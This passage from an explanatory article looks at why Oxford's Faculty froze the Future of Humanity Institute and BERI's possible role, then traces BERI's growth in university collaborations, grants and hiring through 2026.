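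Several facts count against this explanation. The only donations known to have been earmarked for BERI's work with FHI came after the freeze, so they cannot have provoked it. BERI also worked with groups at Berkeley and Cambridge, and those universities did not close them. If the Faculty did object to an outside body, it was more likely the Future of Humanity Foundation than BERI, because Bostrom chaired the Foundation, it planned to employ people in Britain, and it was recruiting a chief executive in the months just before the freeze. But only the timing links the Foundation to the freeze. Former FHI staff have also described several simpler reasons for the Faculty to be annoyed with FHI, without mentioning an outside employer.

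Even without BERI, FHI's leaders would probably have put off repairing their relationship with the Faculty. They had neglected it for years before BERI had much money to spend on FHI.

### BERI after FHI

BERI continued working with its other clients after FHI closed. In October 2023, around the time the Faculty was deciding to let FHI's contracts lapse, Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for BERI to take on more university groups the following year. BERI selected groups from those that applied and made them eligible for its services.

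By 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, up from 22 collaborations in July 2022. It also said it had "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025". That could mean money BERI received or money it passed on, so the figure is not comparable with the $1.8 million it spent on university collaborations in 2021. The average collaboration is probably quite small either way, since $8.26 million divided among 115 groups would come to about $72,000 each.

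BERI's core staff has not grown nearly as fast, and its own administration appears to have become a bottleneck. In 2026 it was advertising for a deputy director who would eventually take over the organisation. It said the post covered what would be five or six jobs at a larger organisation. The duties included accounting, contractors, legal work and compliance across borders.

BERI's help has changed little since 2017. As well as the deputy director, BERI was looking for an assistant for a robotics laboratory at Princeton, to work ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. BERI would employ the assistant for six months at first, with a good chance of an extension if fundraising went well.
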